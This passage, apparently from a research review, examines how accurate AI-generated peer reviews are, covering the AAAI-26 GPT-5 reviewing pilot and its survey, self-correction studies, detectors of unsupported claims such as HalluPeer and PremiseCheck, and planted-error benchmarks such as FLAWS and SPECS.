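
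The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. The team first ran about 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the outputs before running the rest.

After GPT-5 finished, a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened the reviews for offensive language, bias, clues to the authors' identities, missing sections and ethical concerns about the papers. The team read every review o4-mini flagged and found several papers that broke the anonymity rules. But o4-mini did not receive the papers, so it could not check the reviews for misreadings, such as a mistaken complaint that the sleep trial has no control group.

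When it announced the pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that human experts would review all AI-generated content. Senior committee members did read the AI reviews along with the others, but Biswas and colleagues describe no step in which a person checked every review's claims against the paper before the committee used the review. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI answers a question about who is responsible for a wrong or harmful review by saying that humans make all the decisions and that senior members must exclude harmful content. In practice, accuracy depended on the self-critique and on whoever read the review afterwards.

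### Self-critique as a safeguard

Biswas and colleagues did not count the false claims in the reviews before and after the self-critique, so its effect is unknown. Their benchmark, SPECS, measures only whether the system finds planted errors. Research on other tasks gives some reason to doubt that a model can reliably check its own work.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat their own mistakes differently from other people's. He gave 14 open-source models the same wrong answer in two ways, once as part of the user's message and once as something the model itself had just written. He then calculated a "blind spot":

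blind spot = 1 − (success rate on its own errors / success rate on the user's errors)

A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but only 28 of the same errors in its own answer, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%, so they often failed to correct mistakes in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message.

The models Tsui tested were not reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and Tsui found that the training data for such models contains far more examples of self-correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so a prompt that asks for criticism may help too. But Tsui also tested the models on mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected. Even when these were presented as someone else's, so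 that the blind spot did not apply, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

One possible remedy is to check the finished text in a new session, where the model can't see the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A check in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single check in the original session. Checking twice in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%. Every method found less than 30% of the planted errors. The study was small, had one author and did not involve peer reviews, and Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

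GPT-5 had an easier task in one respect because it could compare each claim in its draft with the paper. But Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluPeer* that existing detectors struggle to separate unsupported claims from legitimate criticism.

Another option is to have a second model defend the paper, as in *DIAGPaper* (2026), where an "author" model rebuts criticisms from several AI reviewers. For a paper on language models for antibodies, the reviewers produced 36 criticisms and the system kept 14. One criticism was that the paper did not try other training objectives. The author model responded that the paper had justified and tested its choice, and the criticism received a validity score of 0.32, below the cutoff of 0.4. Removing the rebuttals hurt performance more than removing any other part of the system. But a rebuttal can also lead the system to discard a true criticism,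 and the example does not show how many of the 22 discarded criticisms were false.

### What authors and committee members thought

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate the human and AI reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine measures of quality and worse on three, and all nine differences are statistically significant. The table gives eight of these differences. A minus sign means that respondents rated the AI reviews worse.

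| Statement about the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
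| Overemphasized minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents considered the AI reviews better at finding technical errors and also more likely to contain them. Both can be true, especially if the AI reviews were longer, because a review with more criticisms is more likely to contain a wrong one, even if each criticism is just as likely to be right. The survey therefore can't show whether GPT-5 made more errors per criticism than people did.

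The size of these differences is also uncertain because Biswas and colleagues pooled responses from authors and committee members, who rated different mixes of reviews. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If authors had given every review a 0 and committee members had given every review a 1, the AI reviews would have averaged more than a third of a point higher, even though neither group preferred them. The actual distortion could be smaller, or could favor the human reviews. Pooling can't explain the whole result, because the differences were larger among authors alone than among committee members alone.

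Overall, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members also answered questions about what the AI had added or missed:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| Overlooked points that a human would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| Changed the respondent's evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

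The second row is the survey's closest measure of coverage. Nearly half of these respondents thought the AI reviewer had missed something a person would have noticed, which fits the *Nature*-family study, where AI and human criticisms only partly overlapped. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI reviewer had raised important points the human reviewers left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

The last row suggests that the AI reviews usually had little influence, but one in seven respondents is still a lot of people at a conference of this size. Biswas and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms that changed those respondents' minds were true.

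Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes. The most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviewer judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other frequent complaints were nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow understanding of the field. Biswas and colleagues list mistakes in reading some equations and tables among the system's weaknesses, so neither the text conversion nor the self-critique had eliminated them.

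One author praised the AI review for spotting ambiguities in how the paper counted the tokens its method kept, but wrote that it "leaned toward exhaustive checklists" instead of identifying what mattered most. The *Nature*-family scientists made the same complaint about misjudged severity, which wastes the time of committee members who must decide which criticisms to take seriously. AAAI-26 respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into specific suggestions for revision.

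### Opinions about accuracy

The survey was voluntary, and few people responded. Verma reports that the submissions had 75,000 different authors, but authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews. Even if each of the 2,009 total responses about AI reviews concerned a different paper, they would cover less than 9% of the papers. People who were impressed or annoyed may have been more likely to respond, and nobody knows which group was larger.

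Everyone also knew which review was AI-written. Before the pilot began, 57.8% of respondents had expected AI reviews to be useful, which could have made their ratings generous. Others objected in principle to AI in peer review and may have rated it harshly. Authors had another reason to prefer the AI review, which could not give their paper a low score. But disappointment over rejection does not seem to fully explain the ratings, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones.

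Some of the human reviewers may have used AI themselves, and Verma points out that the pilot provides no information about this. If some had a chatbot draft their reviews, the survey partly compared one AI system with another.

A larger problem is that nobody checked respondents' opinions about accuracy against the papers. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), an information sheet for participants, describes the aim as comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of human and AI reviews. Authors know their own papers well enough to recognize many misreadings, but they have an interest in dismissing criticism. Committee members are less partial but may not have read the paper closely enough to notice a subtle mistake. Kim and colleagues, discussing their survey at ICML, cite an experiment in which reviewers' confidence and self-reported expertise did not correlate with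 the quality of their reviews, as measured by criteria such as the absence of false claims.

The +0.67 score for identifying technical errors is good evidence that people found the AI reviews technically impressive, but it doesn't measure how often their criticisms were correct. To measure that, experts would have had to check individual criticisms, as they did in the *Nature*-family study. A random sample of a few hundred reviews would have been enough for a useful estimate.

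### Checking 1,356 citations

Biswas and colleagues checked one kind of factual claim in the reviews, their citations. They drew 100 reviews at random and ran the 1,356 citations in them through software from GPTZero, the company that found invented references in NeurIPS papers. The software matched 1,346 citations to published work, marked eight as uncertain and labeled two as fake. The team checked those ten by hand and found that all eight uncertain citations were correct. One of the two labeled fake was a real technical manual, and the other was a real paper cited with the right authors and title but the wrong venue.

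The sample contained no wholly invented references and one with a wrong detail, an error rate of less than 0.1%. Web search probably explains much of this accuracy, because GPT-5 could look up papers instead of recalling them from memory. The team had also told it to cite only published work from leading venues and to check for incomplete citations during the self-critique.

The team found no invented references in a sample of 100 reviews, but a sample of that size can't rule out rare ones. At 95% confidence, the true share of reviews containing an invented reference could still be as high as about 3%, or about 690 of the 22,977 reviews. The team also looked up only the ten citations that GPTZero had flagged, so it would have missed any invented citation that GPTZero failed to flag.

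The check also tests only whether a cited source exists. Suppose an AI reviewer writes that a 2019 trial already tested the same sleep app and found no benefit. If the trial exists but tested a different app, the citation passes the check even though the criticism is false, and an editor might reject the sleep paper as unoriginal. Catching this error would require comparing the 2019 paper with the review, and Biswas and colleagues do not report doing this for any of the 1,356 citations. The check also doesn't cover claims about the submission itself, such as that it lacks a control group, because they cite no outside source.

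## HalluPeer: detecting invented and misread claims in reviews

Checking whether the 22,977 AAAI-26 reviews described the submissions correctly would mean comparing every statement with the paper, which is hardly possible by hand. Lin and colleagues built HalluPeer, published in September 2026, to test whether software can do this checking. They took 38,063 human reviews of 12,000 machine learning papers and had a language model add false sentences to them. A detector must tell the altered text from the original.

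### Nine types of unsupported claim

In HalluPeer, a claim in a review is unsupported if the paper contradicts it or gives no basis for it. Tone and opinion don't count as unsupported claims. For example, if a paper reports a sleep trial with 120 students, a detector should flag a review that says the trial had 60, but not one that calls the trial too small to be interesting.

Lin and colleagues used language models to divide nine broad types of error into 205 specific ones, with experts removing duplicates. The examples below come from human reviews of NeurIPS 2024 submissions, except the temporal one, which is hypothetical.

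| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A wrong figure | Asks why a threshold is 0.5, when the paper sets it at 0.2 |
| Entity | A wrong name or thing | Names the language model Phi-3 instead of Phi-2 |
| False concatenation | Facts about different things run together | Ties a strategy to the wrong kind of game |
| Attribution failure | A result or statement credited wrongly | Describes a figure as showing less than it does |
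| Overgeneralization | A finding stretched too far | Calls a method broadly applicable after tests on one kind of model |
| Reasoning error | A faulty inference or reversed logic | Says a method minimizes what it actually maximizes |
| Hyperbole | An exaggerated result | Extends a claim about three benchmarks to all of them |
| Temporal | A wrong time or tense | Says the sleep trial lasted a year, when the authors only plan a longer one |
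| Context-based meaning | A misused term | Calls a lower bound an upper bound |

The real examples come from 11 errors that the researchers confirmed by hand. In eight of them, the reviewer was summarizing or praising the paper, so the error probably did the authors little harm. The false concatenation was more serious because the reviewer misread "maximax" as "minimax" and claimed that the paper contradicted itself, which an editor could easily have held against it.

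Even confirmed errors can be debatable. In the attribution example, the reviewer wrote that a figure showed several objects being swapped but only one being added. Lin and colleagues counter that the figure also shows other kinds of edits, but the reviewer may have meant only that it never shows two additions at once.

None of HalluPeer's nine types specifically covers wrongly saying that something is missing from a paper, a common complaint among the scientists who graded reviews of *Nature*-family papers. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a separate type for this error, called neglect. Neglect and misunderstanding make up almost all the factual errors in its collection of NLP reviews. A detector could therefore do well on HalluPeer's mix of errors and still miss many of the errors reviewers usually make.

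### Why a review is harder to check than a summary

Most fact-checking software was built for summaries, or for answers based on a few retrieved passages. Everything in a summary should come from the source, so a checker can look for the matching passage and treat a statement without one as an error. But many good criticisms have no matching passage. If a reviewer writes that a sleep study did not ask about caffeine, no sentence in the paper will confirm it. The checker has to search the whole paper to make sure nothing contradicts the claim.

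The evidence may also be far from where a reader would look. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complained that the authors had tested their method only on Gopher, a language model that outsiders could not use. The authors had also repeated the work with a public model, but mentioned this in section 5.6 and put the results in an appendix. The median comment in the NLP reviews has 17 words, while the median paper has about 8,500 tokens.

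Reviewers also mix facts with opinions, often in one sentence. In "Testing on a single university makes the contribution minor," the number of universities can be checked against the paper, but "minor" is a judgment that shouldn't be fact-checked. A question can also imply a claim. "Why was there no control group?" assumes that the sleep trial had none.

People also find this difficult. For *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers to link criticisms in NeurIPS reviews to the specific claims they disputed. When five of the researchers worked on the same small sample, their exact choices matched with an F1 of only 28.5%. In the full set, 48 of the 168 criticisms had no identifiable target claim.

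### Writing errors into real reviews

Lin and colleagues took 1,200 papers from each of ten conferences (ICLR from 2019 to 2024 and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024). Human reviews also contain mistakes, so they had a language model compare each review with the area chair's summary, and altered only reviews whose main points the chair had clearly adopted.

Qwen3-32B, an open model, then checked which types of error would suit each sentence and rewrote sentences to include them. If told to change the number in "The trial included 120 students", it might write "The trial included 210 students". The model then compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that meant the same.

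This last check shows that a sentence has changed, but not that it has become false. Qwen3-32B wrote the error using only the original sentence and the instruction, and later compared only the two sentences, without access to the paper at either step. If a reviewer wrote that a method "may fail" on large datasets and the model changed it to "will fail", the new sentence could still be true. Some of the untouched sentences may also be false, since an area chair can adopt a mistaken criticism. The test labels therefore contain some errors, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many.

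### Results on the altered reviews

The researchers tested detectors on single sentences and on whole reviews, asking whether each review contained an unsupported claim. The table shows accuracy on the NeurIPS 2024 papers. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training on HalluPeer's examples, and the others received only instructions.

| Detector | Whole reviews | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Four ready-made fact-checkers | 0.51–0.52 | 0.49–0.64 |
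| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The two columns have different baselines. Judging by the reported precision and recall, about half of the test reviews contained an inserted error, so guessing would score 0.50, and the ready-made fact-checkers barely beat that. Only about a third of the test sentences were false, so a program that called every sentence true would score about 0.66. That is higher than any of the four fact-checkers and only about 0.14 below GPT-5.2's 0.80.

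GPT-5.2 did badly on whole reviews because it flagged too many. It caught 89% of the altered reviews, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged more than 70% of the unaltered ones. Llama-3.3-70B flagged too few, catching only 22% of the altered reviews.

Whole reviews are harder partly because a single mistake can make the verdict wrong. The average review in HalluPeer has 27 sentences. If a detector checks them one by one and wrongly flags 3% of true sentences, with independent mistakes, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a review with no errors is 1 − 0.97²⁷, or 56%. A detector that reads the whole review at once, by contrast, can easily overlook one false phrase among many true sentences.

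Naming the type of error was even harder. When told that a sentence was false, GPT-5.2 chose the correct type from the nine options 31% of the time. It did best on wrong numbers and worst on false concatenation. It did almost as badly on exaggeration, which requires judging how strong a claim the evidence supports.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, easily beat GPT-5.2 on both tests. Part of the gain may come from learning how Qwen3-32B writes errors. When the researchers had two other models, from Mistral and Meta, write the errors instead, the tuned detector did about as well as before. It therefore probably didn't rely on one model's style, but all three models followed the same instructions. The training examples were also cut off at 4,096 tokens, less than half the length of a typical machine learning paper. The detector therefore often had to learn from incomplete evidence,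 and it may have partly learned to recognize edited sentences.

### Twenty genuine errors in 1,161 reviews

Genuine errors are a better test of a detector than artificial ones. Two experts compared 1,161 human reviews of NeurIPS 2024 submissions with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found unsupported claims in 20 reviews (1.7%). Lin and colleagues ran several detectors on the same reviews, including a Qwen3-32B that they fine-tuned only on artificial errors in ICLR reviews.

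| Detector | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

An editor using the fine-tuned detector would receive 272 alarms, of which 20 would be correct, or about 13 false alarms for each correct one. Each alarm covers a whole review, so the editor would still have to find the false sentence. The detector would save work because the editor could skip more than three-quarters of the reviews, but an alarm alone is very weak evidence against a reviewer.

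The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common the errors are:

share of alarms that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of reviews with an unsupported claim, s is the share of those reviews that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. With p at 1.7%, s at 100% and f at 22.1%, 7% of the reviews it flags contain an unsupported claim. If p were 10%, about a third of the reviews flagged by the same detector would contain one. The detector would therefore be more useful for checking an AI reviewer that often makes unsupported claims than for checking careful human reviewers.

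Fine-tuning made much less difference here than on the artificial errors. The fine-tuned detector caught one more real error and raised 85 fewer false alarms, but it still raised many. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, flagged only 20 reviews for an editor to read, and 17 of them had a real error. It missed three errors that the fine-tuned detector caught, but with only 20 errors in the test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

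Some of the 252 false alarms may have been real errors that the experts overlooked, but another check suggests that this would not change the result much. Lin and colleagues inspected 200 consecutive alarms from a larger set of 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and confirmed only 11 (5.5%). Some of the false alarms arose when the detector flagged an exaggerated claim that the reviewer had quoted from the paper.

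### Checking one comment at a time

Song and colleagues test detectors on individual comments. Flagging a single comment would be more useful to an editor than flagging a whole review. Their dataset contains 9,267 comments on 217 papers and combines expert judgments from three earlier studies, including Du and colleagues' study of NLP reviews and Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers.

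HalluPeer measures accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen false comment a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5, when given the paper, scored 63.2% on the NLP reviews, 66.9% on machine learning and 67.8% on the natural sciences.

Their own system, PremiseCheck, uses two models. The first rewrites a review comment as a few plain statements, or premises, without reading the paper. For example, "Without a control group, the longer sleep could be due to the holidays" might become "The paper reports no control group" and "People sleep longer during holidays". The second model, which is cheaper and returns only probabilities, checks the premise about the control group against the paper and the one about holidays against general knowledge. The comment gets the score of its weakest premise, because a single false premise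 makes the comment wrong.

PremiseCheck was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 and cost about half as much. Accuracy improved when the models checked all the comments in a review together, and combining the two methods in this way raised AUROC on the NLP reviews to 71.5%. Reading a whole review at once evidently doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as the model still scores each comment separately.

In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had already found that models agree better with experts when judging individual premises instead of whole criticisms. Even so, the eight models they tested on human ICLR reviews had F1 scores of only 0.4 to 0.5 at finding criticisms with a false premise and questions that the reviewed paper already answers.

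These results are not comparable with Claude Opus 4.7's much better result of 17 out of 20, because they come from different tests. The experts who found only 20 errors in 1,161 reviews probably picked out the clearest ones. Song and colleagues' set includes harder cases, and some of its labels may be wrong. Annotators examined a sample of the errors that PremiseCheck had missed in the NLP reviews and considered 40% of the labels questionable.

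Song and colleagues recommend using such a checker only to choose comments for a person to examine. In a simulation on the NLP reviews, an area chair read the three most doubtful comments on each paper. With PremiseCheck, the chair found an error in 40% of the papers that had one and missed the errors in the other 60%. With GPT-5.5, the chair found an error in 29%. PremiseCheck also shows the premise that seems false, so the chair can look up one statement instead of rereading the paper.

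### How often AI reviews contain unsupported claims

HalluPeer cannot be used to answer this question because it inserts artificial errors into human reviews. Ou and colleagues noticed that outputs from older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, sometimes denied that a paper discussed a claim at all, but they did not count how often. Two other studies report rates, with conflicting results.

In the NLP reviews used by Song and colleagues, experts had found factual errors in 30 of 405 AI-written comments (7.4%) and 278 of 6,061 human-written ones (4.6%). The comments come from a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, who found that models and people misunderstood papers about equally often. Song and colleagues also count overlooked details, invented statements and inaccurate summaries of the paper as errors. They exclude praise, plain summaries and comments with other flaws, which raises both percentages.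 The AI percentage is based on only 30 errors, made by models that are now more than two years old.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) found fewer errors in AI reviews than in human ones. A judge model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compared each claim in the reviews of 30 ICLR 2021 papers with the paper. Human reviews averaged 0.32 false claims each, and AI reviews averaged from 0.03 (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 0.17 (Qwen3-235B). The AI reviews were also longer. Dividing by the typical number of claims in a review gives an error rate of about 1.4% per claim for people and 0.1% to 0.5% for the models.

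Duarte and colleagues used a very narrow definition, however. They told the judge model to pass anything that could plausibly result from a misunderstanding, so their count covers mainly invented claims and leaves out most misreadings. They suggest that the models made fewer errors because they stayed superficial and made fewer specific claims. They checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and call them largely accurate, but give no error rate. Their figure for human reviews is also nearly 20 times what Lin and colleagues' experts found, even though their definition was narrower, so either the judge model flagged too much or the experts missed a great deal.

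The rates for human reviews alone show how much depends on the definition and on who does the checking:

| Study | What counts as an error | Who judged | Rate in human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Any claim the paper does not support | Two experts | 1.7% of reviews |
| Duarte and colleagues | Clear inventions and false facts | Judge model | 0.32 per review |
| Song and colleagues | Four types of factual error (NLP reviews) | Experts | 4.6% of comments |
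| Ryu and colleagues | Any false premise, stated or implied | Graduate students | 15.2% of criticisms |

For newer models, the best available evidence comes from the *Nature*-family study, in which scientists rejected 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. Song and colleagues examined 178 criticisms from AI and human reviewers that the scientists had rejected with a written reason. GPT-5.5 sorted them by that reason, and two of the researchers repeated the sorting and mostly agreed with it. Of the 178, 65 were factual errors about the paper, 92 were errors of judgment, such as an unreasonable request, and 21 were unclear. If the same proportions hold for the AI reviewers alone, about 5% to 7% of their criticisms were unsupported claims. For reviews with five criticisms each, that is roughly one unsupported claim in every three or four reviews.

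## Planted errors: how many known flaws AI reviewers find

A review can contain no unsupported claims and still miss the paper's worst flaw. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant errors in a paper, give the altered version to an AI reviewer, and usually have a judge model decide whether the review names the error. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer names. In the imaginary sleep trial, a researcher might change "randomly assigned" to "assigned by dormitory" and see whether the reviewer objects that the two groups are no longer comparable.

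### One planted error from start to finish

Xi and colleagues built their benchmark, FLAWS, from 713 altered versions of machine learning papers, each with one planted error, and they document one case in full. The original paper is about reviewers who collude at conferences that let them bid on the papers they want to review. Colluding reviewers can bid on each other's papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro first listed the paper's main claims, including that colluders could get assigned to as many as 30% of each other's papers without being detected.

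Gemini then had to undermine that claim without making the change obvious. It chose the formula that scores how well a reviewer suits a paper. The formula starts from T, the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work, and adds a bonus if the reviewer has bid:

original score with a bid = ½T × 2

altered score with a bid = ½T + 0.1

Without a bid, both versions of the formula give a score of ½T. When T is 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid doubles the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original version but raises it only to 0.36 in the altered one. The colluders' success is hard to believe with such a small bonus, but the altered formula doesn't look odd by itself.

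New sessions of Gemini checked that the error was valid and not too easy, then searched the altered paper for mistakes. They missed this error, so the researchers kept it. Gemini also listed five other passages that the error undermines, including sentences that report the 30% figure.

In the test, five models read the altered PDF. Each could return up to ten passages that might contain an error, most serious first. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four passages, all wrong. Grok 4 returned seven, and the sixth contained the altered formula. That passage's wording scored 0.62 for similarity to the planted passage, above the cutoff of 0.5. A judge model rejected the match, but Xi and colleagues required only one of the two checks to succeed, so Grok 4 got credit.

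This scoring measures whether a model can locate an error. Grok 4 did not have to explain what was wrong with the formula, and a model that quoted a sentence about the 30% figure would have passed without noticing the formula. The automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators in 246 of 253 cases, so the scoring is at least consistent. Most other tests also require the review to identify the specific error.

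### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak put ten errors into each of ten openly licensed psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. His first set of errors was too easy to show differences between the models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. A judge model then compared every comment from the AI reviewers with the planted errors. The table shows seven of the eleven systems he ranked between March and June 2026.

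| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.03 |
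| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | subscription |

GPT-5.5 caught the most errors but made about 51 comments per paper. Roughly 440 of its 512 comments did not match a planted error, and nobody checked whether they were right. Many may describe real problems in the original papers, but if even one in ten were wrong, each paper would have received about four false criticisms. The agents that reviewed *Nature*-family papers were limited to five criticisms per review, and on average fewer than one was false.

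Long lists also take time to answer. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) describes an AI that raised more than 30 points about one paper, and notes that in a standard journal review the authors must respond to every point. GPT-5.5's lists were longer than that.

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so the ranking partly measures how much each system writes. Claude Opus 4.8 caught eight fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, but it also made about a third fewer comments. But GPT-5.5 made 192 more comments with reasoning off than with it on, and caught five fewer errors. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors, and he only spot-checked the errors and the judge model's verdicts.

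### Deleted text

The seven errors that no system caught, out of 100, were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements.

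Deletions are hard to detect because no sentence in the altered paper is wrong. Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence saying that 20 students stopped using the sleep app. The methods section still says that 120 students took part, and the results table still adds up to 100. A reviewer has to compare the two and notice that 20 are missing. If the methods section had never given the total, nobody could have noticed the deletion. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed even though they received both the original document and a shortened copy. His own systems received only the altered paper.

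Telling AI reviewers to look harder for missing information may help them catch more deletions, but it may also lead them to report more information as missing when it is there. The scientists who graded reviews of *Nature*-family papers often complained of this mistake in AI reviews. A test that counts only caught errors would show the gain but not the additional misreadings.

### Pooling several reviewers

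The systems Litvak tested together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. The general-purpose models together caught 91. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. Refine.ink, a commercial service, caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. It was among the best at finding problems with study design and statistics but among the weakest on causal claims and incomplete reporting.

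Even so, the systems miss many of the same errors. If their misses were independent, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates (0.29 × 0.34 × … × 0.70), or about 0.015%, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven, which suggests that some errors are hard for every current system and that adding more reviewers of the same kind won't find them.

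Pooling the eleven systems' reviews also combines their comments, which total 3,641, or 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, which software can merge, but the pool includes any false criticism that any one system made.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a smaller gain. Their best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors with GPT-5.5, and runs of the same system with six different models together caught 83.3%. The 95% interval for the improvement is 8.1 to 15.1 points, so the benefit is clear, but they did not measure how many false criticisms the additional runs produced.

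### Recall by type of error

Recall differs widely between types of error, which an overall figure does not show. Biswas and colleagues tested the staged system from the AAAI-26 conference on SPECS, a set of 783 altered versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. GPT-5.4 wrote the errors, which fall into the five categories that the system's stages examine. For comparison, the researchers generated reviews with a single prompt.

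| Type of error | Altered papers | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The staged system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the single prompt. The gain was largest for errors in a paper's story, such as a claim that the evidence does not support. Asking directly about each aspect of a paper seems to help most with the errors that an ordinary review is worst at catching.

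For four of the five types, the final review caught at least as many errors as the matching stage, because other stages sometimes found them too. The exception was significance, where the matching stage caught 82 of the 154 errors but the final reviews mentioned only 69. The system dropped at least 13 errors it had found, either when it condensed its findings into a draft or when it revised the draft after the self-critique. Biswas and colleagues do not trace which step was responsible. Such omissions may partly explain why AAAI-26 participants complained most often that the AI reviewer judged novelty and significance poorly.

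Some of the omissions that SPECS counts as misses may have been reasonable. Two people independently examined 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review and nine were too minor, and they split on the other four. Both thought only three of the seven significance errors and three of the seven presentation errors were worth raising. The sample is far too small to correct the recall figures, but it suggests that the low scores on these two types partly reflect poorly chosen errors.

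Nguyen and colleagues used papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. Their main results cover 24 papers, three from each field. They compared a single prompt with three review systems. One of these systems, OpenAIReview from a University of Chicago lab, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. The table shows recall for three of the four methods.

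| Type of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Small changes to the mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

GPT-5.5 did worst on changed signs, subscripts and numbers, even though a reader could in principle catch these within one equation. The running summary barely improved recall on these errors but raised it by 10 to 18 points on the other types. Some of the mathematical changes may not have been real errors. When the researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered claims about results.

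Reviewer3 could write good reviews and still score low on this test, because it makes only about seven comments per paper, compared with 19 for OpenAIReview, and selects the ones it rates most important. A planted-error test penalizes it for every error it leaves out, even if it mentions more serious problems. The test therefore favors exhaustive systems like OpenAIReview, which Nguyen and colleagues themselves deployed to the public.

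### Why the best scores range from 39% to 99%

GPT-5 had the highest recall in FLAWS, at 39.1%. That figure is low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded every error that the model planting it could also find, so it covers only errors that one strong model had already missed. The filters kept only 7% of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote and 39% of the 4,025 Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

GPT-5 had the highest recall even on the errors it had planted and then missed, locating 30.9% of them on the second attempt. Part of this improvement came from more lenient scoring, since only the second attempt let a judge model approve a match that the wording test had rejected. Some of it was probably also chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Litvak's repeated runs found nothing new, so it is unclear how much an editor would gain by running the same reviewer twice.

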